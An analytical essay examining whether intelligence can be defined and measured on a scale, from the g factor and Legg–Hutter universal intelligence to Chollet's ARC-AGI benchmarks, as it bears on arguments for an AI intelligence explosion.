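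Thomson warned against concluding that general ability is a fiction. He thought the mathematics left the question entirely open, and there are good objections to his alternative. Van der Maas and colleagues summarise those of Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck, two prominent defenders of g. If tests load on g because they draw on many processes, very narrow tests should have low loadings, but some have high ones. Some seemingly unrelated tests correlate strongly, while two similar ones, repeating a list of digits forwards and repeating it backwards, correlate only modestly. And brain damage sometimes destroys one specific ability, whereas on Thomson's model losing any group of bonds should slightly harm many abilities.

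These facts are strong evidence against the theory that tests draw on mental processes at random, but much weaker evidence against theories in which the overlap is more structured. One such theory is process overlap theory, which Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed in 2016. *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* (2023) explains that in this theory some processes are general and others belong to one kind of task, such as verbal or spatial work. Tests draw on the general processes more often, so most of the overlap comes from them. Damage to a specialised process could then impair only one kind of task. The article's reasons for preferring the theory include its greater simplicity and its expected benefits for equity, but only simplicity would be a reason to think it true.

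Process overlap theory is a middle position. In this theory, there is no single general ability, but there are a limited number of processes that many tasks need. A machine that improved its own versions of those processes would get better at a wide range of tasks, and it would have far fewer than a hundred things to work on.

### Abilities that help each other grow

Thomson's tests correlate because they measure some of the same things. Van der Maas and colleagues propose instead that abilities start out unrelated and come to correlate because each helps the others develop. A child with a better short-term memory finds it easier to learn good strategies, for example, and good strategies make better use of short-term memory. They call this mutualism, a term from biology, and borrow their equation from models of species that benefit one another:

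dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ, summed over every j other than i

Here xᵢ is the level of ability i, and aᵢ sets how fast it grows. Kᵢ is the level it would reach on its own, given the person's biological resources for it. Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps ability i. Without that help, each ability would follow an S-shaped curve up to Kᵢ. With it, growth stops at

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

so each ability ends up at its own limit plus a contribution from every other ability.

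They simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. They drew every K independently, so nobody had a general advantage built in, and set every M to 0.05. The correlations between the final abilities were close to 0.5, and a single factor fitted the data well. When they set M to zero, the correlations disappeared.

Two simulated people could reach the same high score, one through an exceptional memory and the other through a talent for language. But unlike Thomson's modules, these abilities affect one another. With the settings above, raising a person's limit for one ability by 1 point eventually raises that ability by about 1.14 points and each of the other fifteen by 0.19. If M were above about 0.067, the abilities would grow indefinitely. Van der Maas and colleagues rule this out as unrealistic for people, but it shows that separate abilities could in principle all grow indefinitely without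 a general ability behind them.

Mutualism also fits a 1949 study by Nancy Bayley, which found essentially no correlation between children's test scores in their first three years and their scores at 18. In the mutualism model, a child's starting level and growth rate don't affect the final level, so early scores should predict little. This is only modest support, because tests for infants may measure different things from tests for teenagers. Van der Maas and colleagues also didn't fit the model to real test scores, so their simulation shows only that mutual help could produce the positive manifold.

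Better correlation data won't settle which explanation is right. Cosma Shalizi points out in *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) that Thomson's model can match a factor model's correlations as closely as anyone likes. Choosing between the two models requires knowledge of the mechanisms, or at least evidence from some other feature of the data.

### g and the five requirements

The g factor ranks people well. Factors from different sets of tests correlate above 0.95, so changing the tests would move few people far in the ranking. The g factor is also fairly broad, because it is calculated from performance on many kinds of test.

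The scale is much weaker. An IQ score gives a person's distance from the average, which test makers set at 100, usually with 15 points to a standard deviation. Zero on this scale is as arbitrary as zero Celsius, so g can't provide the justified scale that the growth equation needs.

Bostrom imagines being told that a future AI will have an IQ of 6,455. On the usual scale, that is more than 420 standard deviations above the average, where there are no people to compare it with. He thinks we would have no idea what such an AI could do, and that it might just be a bundle of special-purpose algorithms for solving test questions. *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes him on this. MIRI, which Yudkowsky co-founded, takes an intelligence explosion very seriously, but sees no obvious reason to expect a number that is even as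 informative about generally intelligent machines as g is about people.

One reason for doubt is that g describes differences among people, whose brains all have roughly the same design. Everyone who takes a mental test needs oxygen, but oxygen doesn't appear in the g factor because they all have enough of it. Similarly, whatever makes every healthy human brain capable of language or planning could be essential to intelligence yet contribute nothing to g. Yudkowsky's comparison between humans and chimpanzees is about a difference between two brain designs, so the human g factor is no evidence either way about what causes that difference.

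The strength of g depends on who takes the tests. Researchers at Columbia University found an average correlation of only 0.06 between laboratory tests and students' marks. Spearman mostly blamed hasty testing, but he also observed that university students are a select group who differ less from one another, which lowers all the correlations. If choosing a different group of people can weaken the factor, we can't assume that it carries over to machines with different designs and training.

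Whether a higher g would improve AI research depends on which explanation of g is right. If g is a single cause, strengthening it would improve AI research along with everything else. On Thomson's model, improving some modules would help only if AI research uses them. On the mutualism model, improving another ability would help only to the extent that it supports the abilities used in AI research, and nobody has measured those links in an AI.

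### Causes that machines might share

Someone who believes g reflects a common cause can accept most of this and reply that the cause need not share the statistic's limits. Suppose people with more efficient neurons do better at everything. An AI's software could also become more efficient and its chips faster, which might help it with every task. The defender of a takeoff could then argue from efficiency or speed instead of g.

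Speed is the clearest case, because it has a true zero and applies to both brains and computers. MIRI imagines a small community of AI scientists whose only advantage over human scientists is thinking a million times faster. They could make about 115 years of intellectual progress in an hour. Ernest Davis, the computer scientist whose criticisms MIRI is answering, had objected that running faster only saves time, and MIRI replies that the ability to save time is exactly what we should worry about.

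MIRI is right that a takeoff is largely a matter of time. But speed only multiplies what a machine can already do, so it doesn't help with a kind of work the machine can't do at all. MIRI also concedes that if a discovery requires a particle accelerator, building the accelerator may take longer than the thinking. Speed therefore meets the requirement about scale much better than g does, but it doesn't provide breadth by itself.

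Tredoux suggests a different reason why generality might carry over to machines. Raven's matrices, which are visual pattern puzzles, look nothing like vocabulary tests, yet both load heavily on g. He thinks this may be because problems that look different can be turned into the same problem, as machine-learning systems do when they translate between kinds of data. In that case, part of the explanation for g would lie in the tasks, which are the same for humans and machines. If Tredoux is right, AI systems that take many different tests should also show a general factor, and Krakauer and other researchers have begun to look for one.

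## Can intelligence be defined mathematically for any agent?

The g factor comes from comparing people with one another, so it gives no way to place a machine of a different design. Some computer scientists have tried to avoid this problem by defining intelligence without mentioning people. The best-known attempt is Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They surveyed definitions from psychology and AI and settled on the statement that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of ...". (An agent is anything that acts, whether a person, an animal or a program.) They then turned this definition into a formula.

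### Universal intelligence

In Legg and Hutter's set-up, each time an agent acts, its environment responds with an observation and a reward, a number from 0 to 1. The rewards define the goal. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up on two coins and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent notices after a while and changes its guess. Almost any game, test or job can fit this pattern.

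An agent's universal intelligence is a weighted sum of how well it does everywhere:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, understood as a rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
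- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it. A long random string has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string can.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

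Suppose there were only two environments, a simple one with K = 3 and a complex one with K = 10.

| | Simple environment (K = 3) | Complex environment (K = 10) | Υ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 2^(−3) = 0.125 | 2^(−10) ≈ 0.001 | |
| Agent A's expected reward | 0.8 | 0 | 0.100 |
| Agent B's expected reward | 0.5 | 1 | 0.063 |

Agent A easily outscores agent B, even though A earns nothing in the complex environment and B is perfect there, because the simple environment counts 128 times as much. B's perfect performance in the complex environment adds no more to its total score than improving from 0.5 to 0.508 in the simple one would.

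Some weighting is unavoidable because infinitely many environments can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter justify theirs with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence. Given 2, 4, 6, 8, most people expect 10 next. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers but gives 58 as the fifth. Intelligence tests count 10 as the right answer, and Legg and Hutter want a measure that likewise favours agents that prefer simpler explanations.

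They also like that the weighting gives specialists low scores. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, scores very low because it excels in one fairly complex environment and fails in the rest. A trivial program that records which actions have brought rewards, and usually repeats them, scores higher.

That is reasonable for chess, but the takeoff argument depends on AI research, which is also a particular and complicated environment. If describing it took 1,000 bits, surely an underestimate, its weight would be about one in 10^301. Complex environments can still matter as a group because there are so many of them, but any single one has almost no effect on an agent's universal intelligence. Two agents could therefore have practically the same universal intelligence even though only one of them could do AI research.

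### Why nobody can calculate it

No program can compute K for every environment. If you have a 50-bit program that describes an environment, you would have to rule out every shorter program to be sure that K is 50. Some of the shorter programs will still be running whenever you stop to check, and there is no general way to tell whether they will ever finish.

Legg and Hutter accept this. They compare intelligence to randomness, which mathematicians define as the absence of any pattern even though nobody can check a sequence for every possible pattern. Defining randomness by a fixed list of tests would be worse, because someone could construct a perfectly regular sequence that passed them all. For a practical test, they suggest running agents in a large sample of randomly generated environments and replacing K with a measure that accounts for running time as well as program length. Legg and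 Veness took up the project in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), where they describe the original measure as "only asymptotically computable", meaning that one can get closer and closer to the true value but can't know how close.

Universal intelligence applies to people in principle, but nobody knows what people would score. Legg and Hutter wonder whether some learning algorithms would score higher, since much of the human brain is specialised for information from the human senses. This is a problem for an argument that starts from "human level", because that level has no known score on this measure.

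### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program also depends on the language it is written in, so defining K requires choosing a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Switching to another machine changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that makes one machine simulate the other. That is harmless for many purposes, but a difference of 100 bits in K changes the weight by a factor of about 10^30.

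Legg and Hutter knew that a change of machine could reorder agents. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, as long as the machines were simple ones. Eight years later Hutter helped to show how large it could be. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, use a close variant of the measure in which later rewards count for less, and they prove two results about it:

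- Take any agent that a computer could run, and any margin, however small. Some reference machine puts that agent within the margin of the highest possible score. The agent can be one that does nothing.
- Take AIXI, the agent with the highest possible score on some given machine, and any margin ε. Some other machine gives AIXI a score of at most ε while the best agents score at least 1 − ε.

AIXI is Hutter's ideal agent. It considers every environment consistent with what it has seen so far, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. The choice of reference machine can nevertheless give AIXI a very low score. Suppose AIXI's first move is "left", and in some environment going left brings a reward of 0 forever, while any other first move brings 1 forever. On some reference machines, this environment is so easy to describe that it gets 99.9% of the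 total weight. AIXI then scores at most 0.001. An agent that goes right and then does nothing scores at least 0.999, which makes it at least 999 times as intelligent as AIXI.

Leike and Hutter conclude that universal intelligence is "entirely subjective". They agree that the rigged machines in their paper are unnatural choices, but nobody has found a principle that picks out the natural ones. One proposal is to allow only machines that can imitate an ordinary machine with a short program. But for a margin of 0.001, one of the rigged machines needs only about ten extra bits to do that, and someone would still have to choose the ordinary machine.

 

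These results mean that the formula can't rank agents until someone decides how much each environment matters, though they don't imply that all rankings are equally good. Even the preference for simple environments is disputed. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

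### A ceiling of 1

The weights add up to at most 1, and so do the rewards in each environment, so no agent's universal intelligence can exceed 1. If people scored 0.1, nothing could be more than ten times as intelligent as a person, and the targets of 100 to 1,000 times the human level that Thorstad collects would be impossible by definition. A thousandfold gain would be possible only if people scored below 0.001.

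The ceiling can be even more restrictive. Leike and Hutter mention a natural-looking way of balancing the weights so that an agent acting at random scores one-half. By that measure, the most intelligent agent possible would be less than twice as intelligent as the random one.

Ratios of the intelligence score Υ are not very meaningful. Suppose the best possible score is 0.9 and an agent improves from 0.8 to 0.899. Its score has risen by about 12%, but its distance from the best possible score has shrunk by a factor of 100, from 0.1 to 0.001. The formula gives no reason to prefer either measure of the improvement.

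People who talk about orders of magnitude of intelligence therefore can't mean ratios of universal intelligence. Υ also can't follow the hyperbolic growth equation to infinity. But the ceiling on Υ isn't evidence that machines will stop near the human level, because a small rise in Υ could make an enormous practical difference.

### Optimisation power

Yudkowsky's measure has no fixed ceiling. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), he asks how small a target an agent has hit. You rank all possible outcomes by the agent's preferences, count those at least as good as the one it achieved, and compare that number with the total:

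optimisation power = log₂(all outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good as the one achieved)

Suppose a delivery van could take any of 1,024 routes and its owner wants the shortest. A program that finds the shortest has hit a target of one in 1,024, which is 10 bits. The second shortest is worth 9 bits, because two routes are at least as good, and the 512th is worth 1 bit. (A blind choice averages about 1.4 bits, so a single result proves little.)

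The calculation assumes that the agent ranks outcomes by preference. A jumbled sequence of 30 coin flips counts as 30 bits of optimisation only if a mind wanted exactly that sequence. To identify an agent's preferences, Yudkowsky proposes inferring them from part of the evidence and then checking whether they help predict the rest. Only the ranking matters, so the best route scores one bit more than the second best whether it saves a second or an hour.

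It also presupposes a measure over outcomes, which determines what counts as chance. If the driver would find the shortest route half the time just by following the road signs, finding it is worth 1 bit instead of 10. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) uses a default distribution for this, which describes what one would expect if the agent did nothing or took some standard action. Yudkowsky thinks the choice of baseline helps explain why people say AI has made no progress. They give no credit for solutions that seem obvious to them, however hard those solutions would be for a chimpanzee to find.

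Optimisation power alone isn't intelligence. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that wealth and power also help people achieve unlikely goals, and another complained that the measure depends mostly on the size of the problem. Bits from independent problems add up, so a firm that used the same program to route a thousand vans would get 10,000 bits from it, though the program would be no more intelligent than when it routed one.

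Yudkowsky therefore defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". He suggests measuring efficiency by dividing optimisation power by the resources used. A thousand vans need about a thousand times as much computing, so the program's efficiency stays the same. Evolution has produced astonishing designs but needs millions of real trials, so Yudkowsky considers it extremely stupid. "Cross-domain" refers to the range of problems an agent can solve. A bee builds only hives and a beaver only dams, while a person can watch both and build a dam with a honeycomb structure.

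MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* (2013) treats Legg and Hutter's one-sentence definition as the same idea as Yudkowsky's "optimization power". The two proposals share a difficulty. Yudkowsky gives no rule for combining bits from different domains, and somebody has to decide whether the relevant resource is time, energy, money or data. He concedes that nobody can calculate exact optimisation power for most real problems and offers it as an ideal to approximate.

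Bits are also a logarithmic scale, like Elo ratings, so how much optimisation power grows depends on whether it is measured in bits or by the size of the target. Going from 20 bits to 30 is a 50% gain in bits, but it makes the target about a thousand times smaller.

A newer proposal, in Choi's *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026), calculates a system's "intelligence density" by dividing the logarithm of the number of independent outputs it can produce by the length of its full description. This separates memorising from generalising quite well. A multiplication table has to grow as it covers more numbers, so its density falls towards zero, while a fixed program for multiplying can handle ever larger numbers, so its density rises without limit. But this means the same program has roughly a thousand times the density on million-digit numbers that it has on thousand-digit ones.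 Choi accepts that the measure is relative to a domain. That makes it unsuitable for the takeoff argument, because density can rise a thousandfold without any change to the program, so a rise doesn't show that the program has improved.

### The no-free-lunch theorems

A definition that covers every possible problem seems to conflict with the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. They proved that if all possible problems count equally, every search method does equally well on average.

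In a simple prediction problem, a program sees the first three digits of a four-digit binary sequence and has to predict the fourth. There are 16 possible sequences. Whatever the first three digits are, one sequence continues with 0 and another with 1, so every rule, whether "repeat the third digit" or "predict its opposite", is right for exactly 8 of the 16. If this held for all problems, an agent that did better on some problems would do equally worse on others, and no agent could be more intelligent in general than any other.

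But real problems don't all count equally. Suppose the digits record whether it rained on successive days, and the weather matches the previous day's 70% of the time. Predicting "same as the last digit" is then right 70% of the time, and predicting "opposite" only 30%. Legg and Hutter point out that the theorems don't apply to their formula, because it gives simple environments more weight. Yudkowsky similarly observes that the vast majority of possible universes have no structure, whereas human minds work in a lawful one whose processes aren't too complicated.

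This reply succeeds because one method can beat another on every problem that anyone will ever face and lose only on patternless problems that never come up. The theorems don't rule out a machine surpassing people at everything people care about, but they do show that no method is better without some assumption about the world. How general a method can be depends on how much structure real problems share. If predicting protein shapes and negotiating treaties involve similar regularities, one better method could help with both. Otherwise, an AI would have to master them separately.

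### Is human intelligence general?

The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* describes a public argument in December 2025 between two leading AI researchers about whether even people have general intelligence. LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He argued that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. He gave the example of chess, which he said people play badly compared with machines because they don't have enough memory to explore the tree of possible moves.

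Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but said that a general system can in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He considers both human brains and today's large AI models to be approximately such systems. He also found it remarkable that people had invented chess, science and the 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

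LeCun and three co-authors replied the following year in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that even if brains could in theory compute anything, people have finite memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

Neither side's notion of generality is much use for the takeoff argument. Hassabis's notion doesn't come in degrees. An old laptop with unlimited memory could run any program, so in his sense it would be as general as a superintelligence. The systems differ in how much time, memory and data they need, but he sets those differences aside by saying "given enough."

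The "tiny sliver" argument applies to every possible machine, so it does not rule out superintelligence. Suppose a rule turns a light on or off depending on the positions of 300 switches. Nearly all such rules have no pattern, so storing one would mean listing the answer for each of about 10^90 combinations, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. Any machine, including a superintelligent one, could therefore handle only a sliver of all problems. If people are as specialised as LeCun thinks, machines have more room to surpass them. His argument is a stronger objection to the idea of a single "human level" that a machine reaches at a particular moment.

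### Adaptability instead of generality

Goldfeder and colleagues want the field to pursue what they call superhuman adaptable intelligence instead of artificial general intelligence. A system with this intelligence could adapt to exceed people at any task they can do, and also to do useful tasks they can't. They propose to measure it by how quickly the system learns new skills. This is close to Chollet's idea of intelligence as efficient learning, although they object to calling it general.

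The paper rejects Legg and Hutter's definition as unachievable. It argues that if an agent divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, the share for each task approaches zero, so a specialist will do better. This argument goes beyond the no-free-lunch theorems, and it holds only if effort spent on one task does little for the others. The paper acknowledges that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure and hurt when they compete for the same capacity. Its main example of successful specialisation is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures.

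The paper's proposed goal, superhuman adaptable intelligence, would fit the argument for a fast takeoff well, even though the paper is easy to read as an argument against one. AI research is a task people can do, so such a system could by definition learn to do it better than they can. Specialisation would not prevent broad gains, because software is easy to copy and one adaptable system could become thousands of specialists, each trained for a different job.

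Learning speed is also a better quantity than most, because "twice as fast" has a clear meaning when one system learns a skill in half the time another takes. But measuring overall learning speed would require weights for different skills. Goldfeder and colleagues count only tasks that have utility but leave open what utility is, mentioning economic value and societal agreement as options. Speed also depends on what a system already knows, since one that has mastered chess will probably learn a chess variant quickly.

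### The definitions and the five requirements

| Requirement | Universal intelligence | Efficient optimisation across domains | Speed of adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to people and machines | In principle, but nobody knows the human score | Yes, if one can infer what they want | Yes |
| Ranks them | Only after someone chooses a reference machine | On one task; overall only with agreed weights | On one skill; overall only with agreed weights |
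| Supports claims about growth | It has a zero, but the ceiling rules out large multiples | Bits and odds give different growth rates | Yes for one skill, but not overall |
| A higher value causes better AI research | No, it summarises performance | Not by itself | Plausibly, where research requires new skills |
| A higher value brings gains across many tasks | Near the top of the scale, but a small rise may come from a few simple environments | Only if the gain extends across domains | Only if learning is faster for many skills |

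Causation is the hardest requirement for a mathematical definition to meet. Universal intelligence is an average of an agent's performance, so it rises only when something else has changed first, like the cost-of-living index to which Thomson compared g.

Defenders of the takeoff argument could use AIXI to get round this. AIXI follows one procedure everywhere, predicting what each action would lead to and choosing the best, so there is a single thing to improve. According to The Decoder, LeCun himself similarly thinks intelligence comes down to predicting the consequences of actions and using the predictions to plan. If real AI systems work like this, better prediction and planning could make them better at AI research and many other tasks at once.

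But AIXI has unlimited computing power, and real systems have to take shortcuts that may work in one field and fail in another. AIXI's behavior also depends on its starting assumptions. Leike and Hutter describe a version that starts out almost certain that departing from a particular routine will bring zero reward forever. As long as the routine keeps producing reasonably high rewards, this AIXI never tries anything else, so it never learns that its assumption is wrong.

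## Can intelligence be measured by learning efficiency or a battery of tests?

Nobody can calculate universal intelligence, so researchers who want to score real machines have to test them. Chollet thinks the tests should measure how efficiently a system learns things it wasn't prepared for. Other researchers borrow a method from psychology and add up a system's results on a battery of tests covering many abilities.

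### Skill that developers can buy

AI researchers usually compare machines by their skill at particular tasks. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that skill is a sign of intelligence in people but not in machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must be good at learning. A chess program may play well because its programmers wrote the strategy into it or trained it on millions of games. Chollet writes that with enough built-in knowledge or training data, developers can give a program as much skill as they like.

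He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. For a single task, his formula comes down to this:

value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

- Value is how much the task matters. Whoever does the measuring chooses it, and Chollet calls the choice subjective.
- Skill is the level of performance the system has to reach.
- Generalisation difficulty is the share of a good solution that is still missing from the simplest program that does perfectly in practice. It is 0 if practice already covers everything that comes up later.
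- Priors are the share of the solution that the system contains before it starts practising.
- Experience is the relevant new information the system receives while practising. If it fails to absorb something, the same information counts again the next time, so slow learners accumulate more experience.

A system's intelligence is the average of this figure over some chosen range of tasks.

Suppose two programs take the same 100 lessons in a card game and then play equally well. Value and skill are both 1, the generalisation difficulty is 0.5, and each program starts with a fifth of the solution (priors of 0.2). The first program learns the missing 0.8 the first time it comes up, so it scores 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5. The second needs much of the material repeated, which brings its experience to 1.8, so it scores 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 1.8) = 0.25. By Chollet's definition the first program is twice as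 intelligent at this task, though watching them play would not reveal the difference. A third program, whose author wrote in the whole strategy, might play just as well but score close to zero.

The denominator is the hard part to measure. Chollet defines priors and experience using Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can compute in general, and he concedes that fully quantifying prior knowledge would be impractical. He recommends comparing only systems that start with similar knowledge, which is a severe restriction now that the leading AI systems have been trained on much of the internet. Nobody knows how much of that text is relevant to a given task. Whether it counts as experience or, once training is over, as prior knowledge matters less, because the formula adds the two together.

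### Coloured grids and unexplained games

Chollet's practical answer was a test that requires very little knowledge. Each task in his Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one task the rule is to find the shape that appears most often, and in another it is to extend a diagonal line so that it bounces off a red obstacle. The puzzles use only ideas that Chollet thinks people are born with, such as objects, goals, small numbers and basic geometry.

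The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, has since added two harder versions, and its *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes all three. ARC-AGI-2 keeps the grids but uses rules with several steps. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games in which the player sees a grid and has a few controls, but gets no instructions and isn't told how to win. The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling* gives early results for ARC-AGI-2, and ARC Prize's *Results* lists the latest for each version.

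| Version | What the test-taker faces | Early AI scores | OpenAI's GPT-6.2, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Puzzles that take people about 30 seconds | About 20% (winner of a 2020 competition) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | Puzzles that take people about 5 minutes | 0% for GPT-4.5, 1–2% for o3 | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | Games that mostly take people a few minutes | 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% |

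ARC-AGI-1 went unsolved for years, but ARC-AGI-3 was solved within six months. The best score was 0.5% when it was released in March 2026. In July, GPT-5.6 reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 reached 30%, and in September GPT-6 scored 99.95%. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper, dated April, had described machines capable of highly efficient adaptation as "still well outside our reach".

Part of that jump comes from the scoring. For each level, ARC Prize divides the number of moves a fairly good human player needs by the number the AI needs, then squares the result. An AI that takes three times as many moves as the human scores 11%, and one that takes the same number scores 100%, so a threefold improvement in efficiency raises the score ninefold.

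When ARC Prize says that people can solve every game, it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it, so no single person has to be able to solve them all. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on an earlier competition, describes a similar rule for version 2.

### What a perfect score shows

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls the result a major milestone but doesn't claim that Astra, the strongest GPT-6 model, is an artificial general intelligence (AGI). ARC Prize uses that term for a system that can learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. Unlike most of life, the games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed rules and definite goals.

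Even within these games, whether Astra learns more efficiently than people depends on which resource you count. It used fewer moves than the typical successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead on this measure even after AI could finish the games. But the run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 for each of the 55 games in the set. Human testers earned about $13 per game they tried, plus $5 for each one they finished, so Astra cost about twenty times as much per game. Chollet's 2019 paper mentions computing, time, energy and risk as further kinds of efficiency, but gives no way to weigh them against each other.

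The number of moves also leaves out what a system learned before the game began, which Chollet wanted to control for. ARC Prize believes that developers, deliberately or not, have trained leading models on large numbers of tasks resembling versions 1 and 2. Google's Gemini 3, for example, used ARC's number code for colours in its reasoning (3 for green, 6 for magenta), although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code. Such training raises a system's score on the benchmark, whereas Chollet's formula would count it as experience and rate the system as less intelligent. It is less likely to explain scores on version 3, because 110 of the 135 games are private and ARC Prize deliberately made them unlike the public ones.

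On the results page, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small both score 96.5% on version 1 and are close on version 2, at 83.9% and 81.7%. On version 3, Sonnet scores 72.4% and Inkling 2.6%. Practice may have inflated some of the older scores, or learning a game by playing it may take abilities that the grid puzzles don't. Either way, the scores on the first two versions were poor predictors of how efficiently these models would learn something new.

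Even a single model can get very different scores. With ARC Prize's standard software, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, Astra scored 62.7% at best. With OpenAI's own method, which preserves the model's reasoning between moves, it scored 99.9%. The second result is legitimate, since people remember their reasoning too, but the difference shows that the test measures a model together with the software around it.

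*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of definitions of AGI, warns that a benchmark like this may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. GPT-6's success is strong evidence that AI can now work out unfamiliar rules in small, closed worlds. It is much weaker evidence about efficiency in Chollet's full sense, because nobody has measured the prior knowledge and experience the system drew on.

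### Chollet's case against an intelligence explosion

Two years before he proposed this definition, Chollet wrote an essay called "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), by Yudkowsky, quotes it passage by passage. Chollet argued that there is no such thing as general intelligence, citing the no-free-lunch theorem and the fact that every intelligent system we know of is highly specialised. He said humans are specialised in being human, just as octopuses are in being octopuses, and doubted that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days.

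Yudkowsky replies that some methods are plainly more general than others in the world we live in. Imagine three ways of predicting coin flips:

1. Always give heads a 73% chance. This is ideal for one particular biased coin and bad for most others.
2. Use Laplace's rule, which sets the chance of heads at (heads so far + 1) ÷ (flips so far + 2). After a couple of hundred flips this does about as well as the first method on its favourite coin, and it also adapts to a coin that lands heads 7% of the time.
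3. Ask a person, who can also notice a repeating pattern such as heads, tails, tails. Laplace's rule would only ever learn that a third of the flips are heads.

Each method handles more kinds of sequence than the one before and does almost as well on the rest. Chollet's later definition is compatible with this because it measures intelligence over a chosen range of tasks.

Chollet's other argument is that "our environment, not our brain, is acting as the bottleneck", according to the essay's summary, which Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*. On this view, human intelligence lies mostly in our civilisation, with its books, tools and other people, so a better brain alone wouldn't achieve much. Yudkowsky answers with the example of Go. Human players learn from masters and a huge store of past games, yet the program AlphaGo Zero learned to play far better than any of them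 in three days by playing only against itself.

Go is a favourable case, because a program can play millions of games against itself and learn immediately who won. Efficient learning would still help where feedback is slow, since a system that needs half as many experiments finishes sooner. But if one experiment takes a month, even a perfect learner must wait a month for the result. This is the stronger part of Chollet's argument, and it doesn't depend on whether general intelligence exists.

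Chollet has become more impressed by AI since then. In a post that Simon Willison quotes, he described ARC-AGI-1 as the most basic test of fluid intelligence possible, one that a system would fail only if it had almost no ability to adapt. He helped design ARC-AGI-3, and the paper that introduced it says that AI agents "will transform software engineering and eventually most of the economy", but that the latest models remain "bottlenecked by human intelligence". After GPT-6, ARC Prize began to consider how its next benchmarks might evaluate recursive self-improvement. Wanting to measure recursive self-improvement doesn't require expecting an intelligence explosion, and none of these later statements withdraws the argument about bottlenecks.

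### Ten abilities at ten per cent each

Some researchers would rather measure breadth directly. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, found that models with higher ARC scores were not reliably better at practical tasks such as answering questions, or more popular with users. They propose to stop asking how intelligent a model is and ask how well it performs across a wide range of tasks. (Popularity with users is poor evidence about research ability, so this finding matters less for a takeoff than for choosing a chatbot.)

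*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt at a broad measure. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of ...". It takes ten broad abilities from a theory of human intelligence that builds on Carroll's hierarchy, adapts the tests psychologists use for them, and gives each ability a tenth of the total score.

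| Ability (maximum 10 points) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

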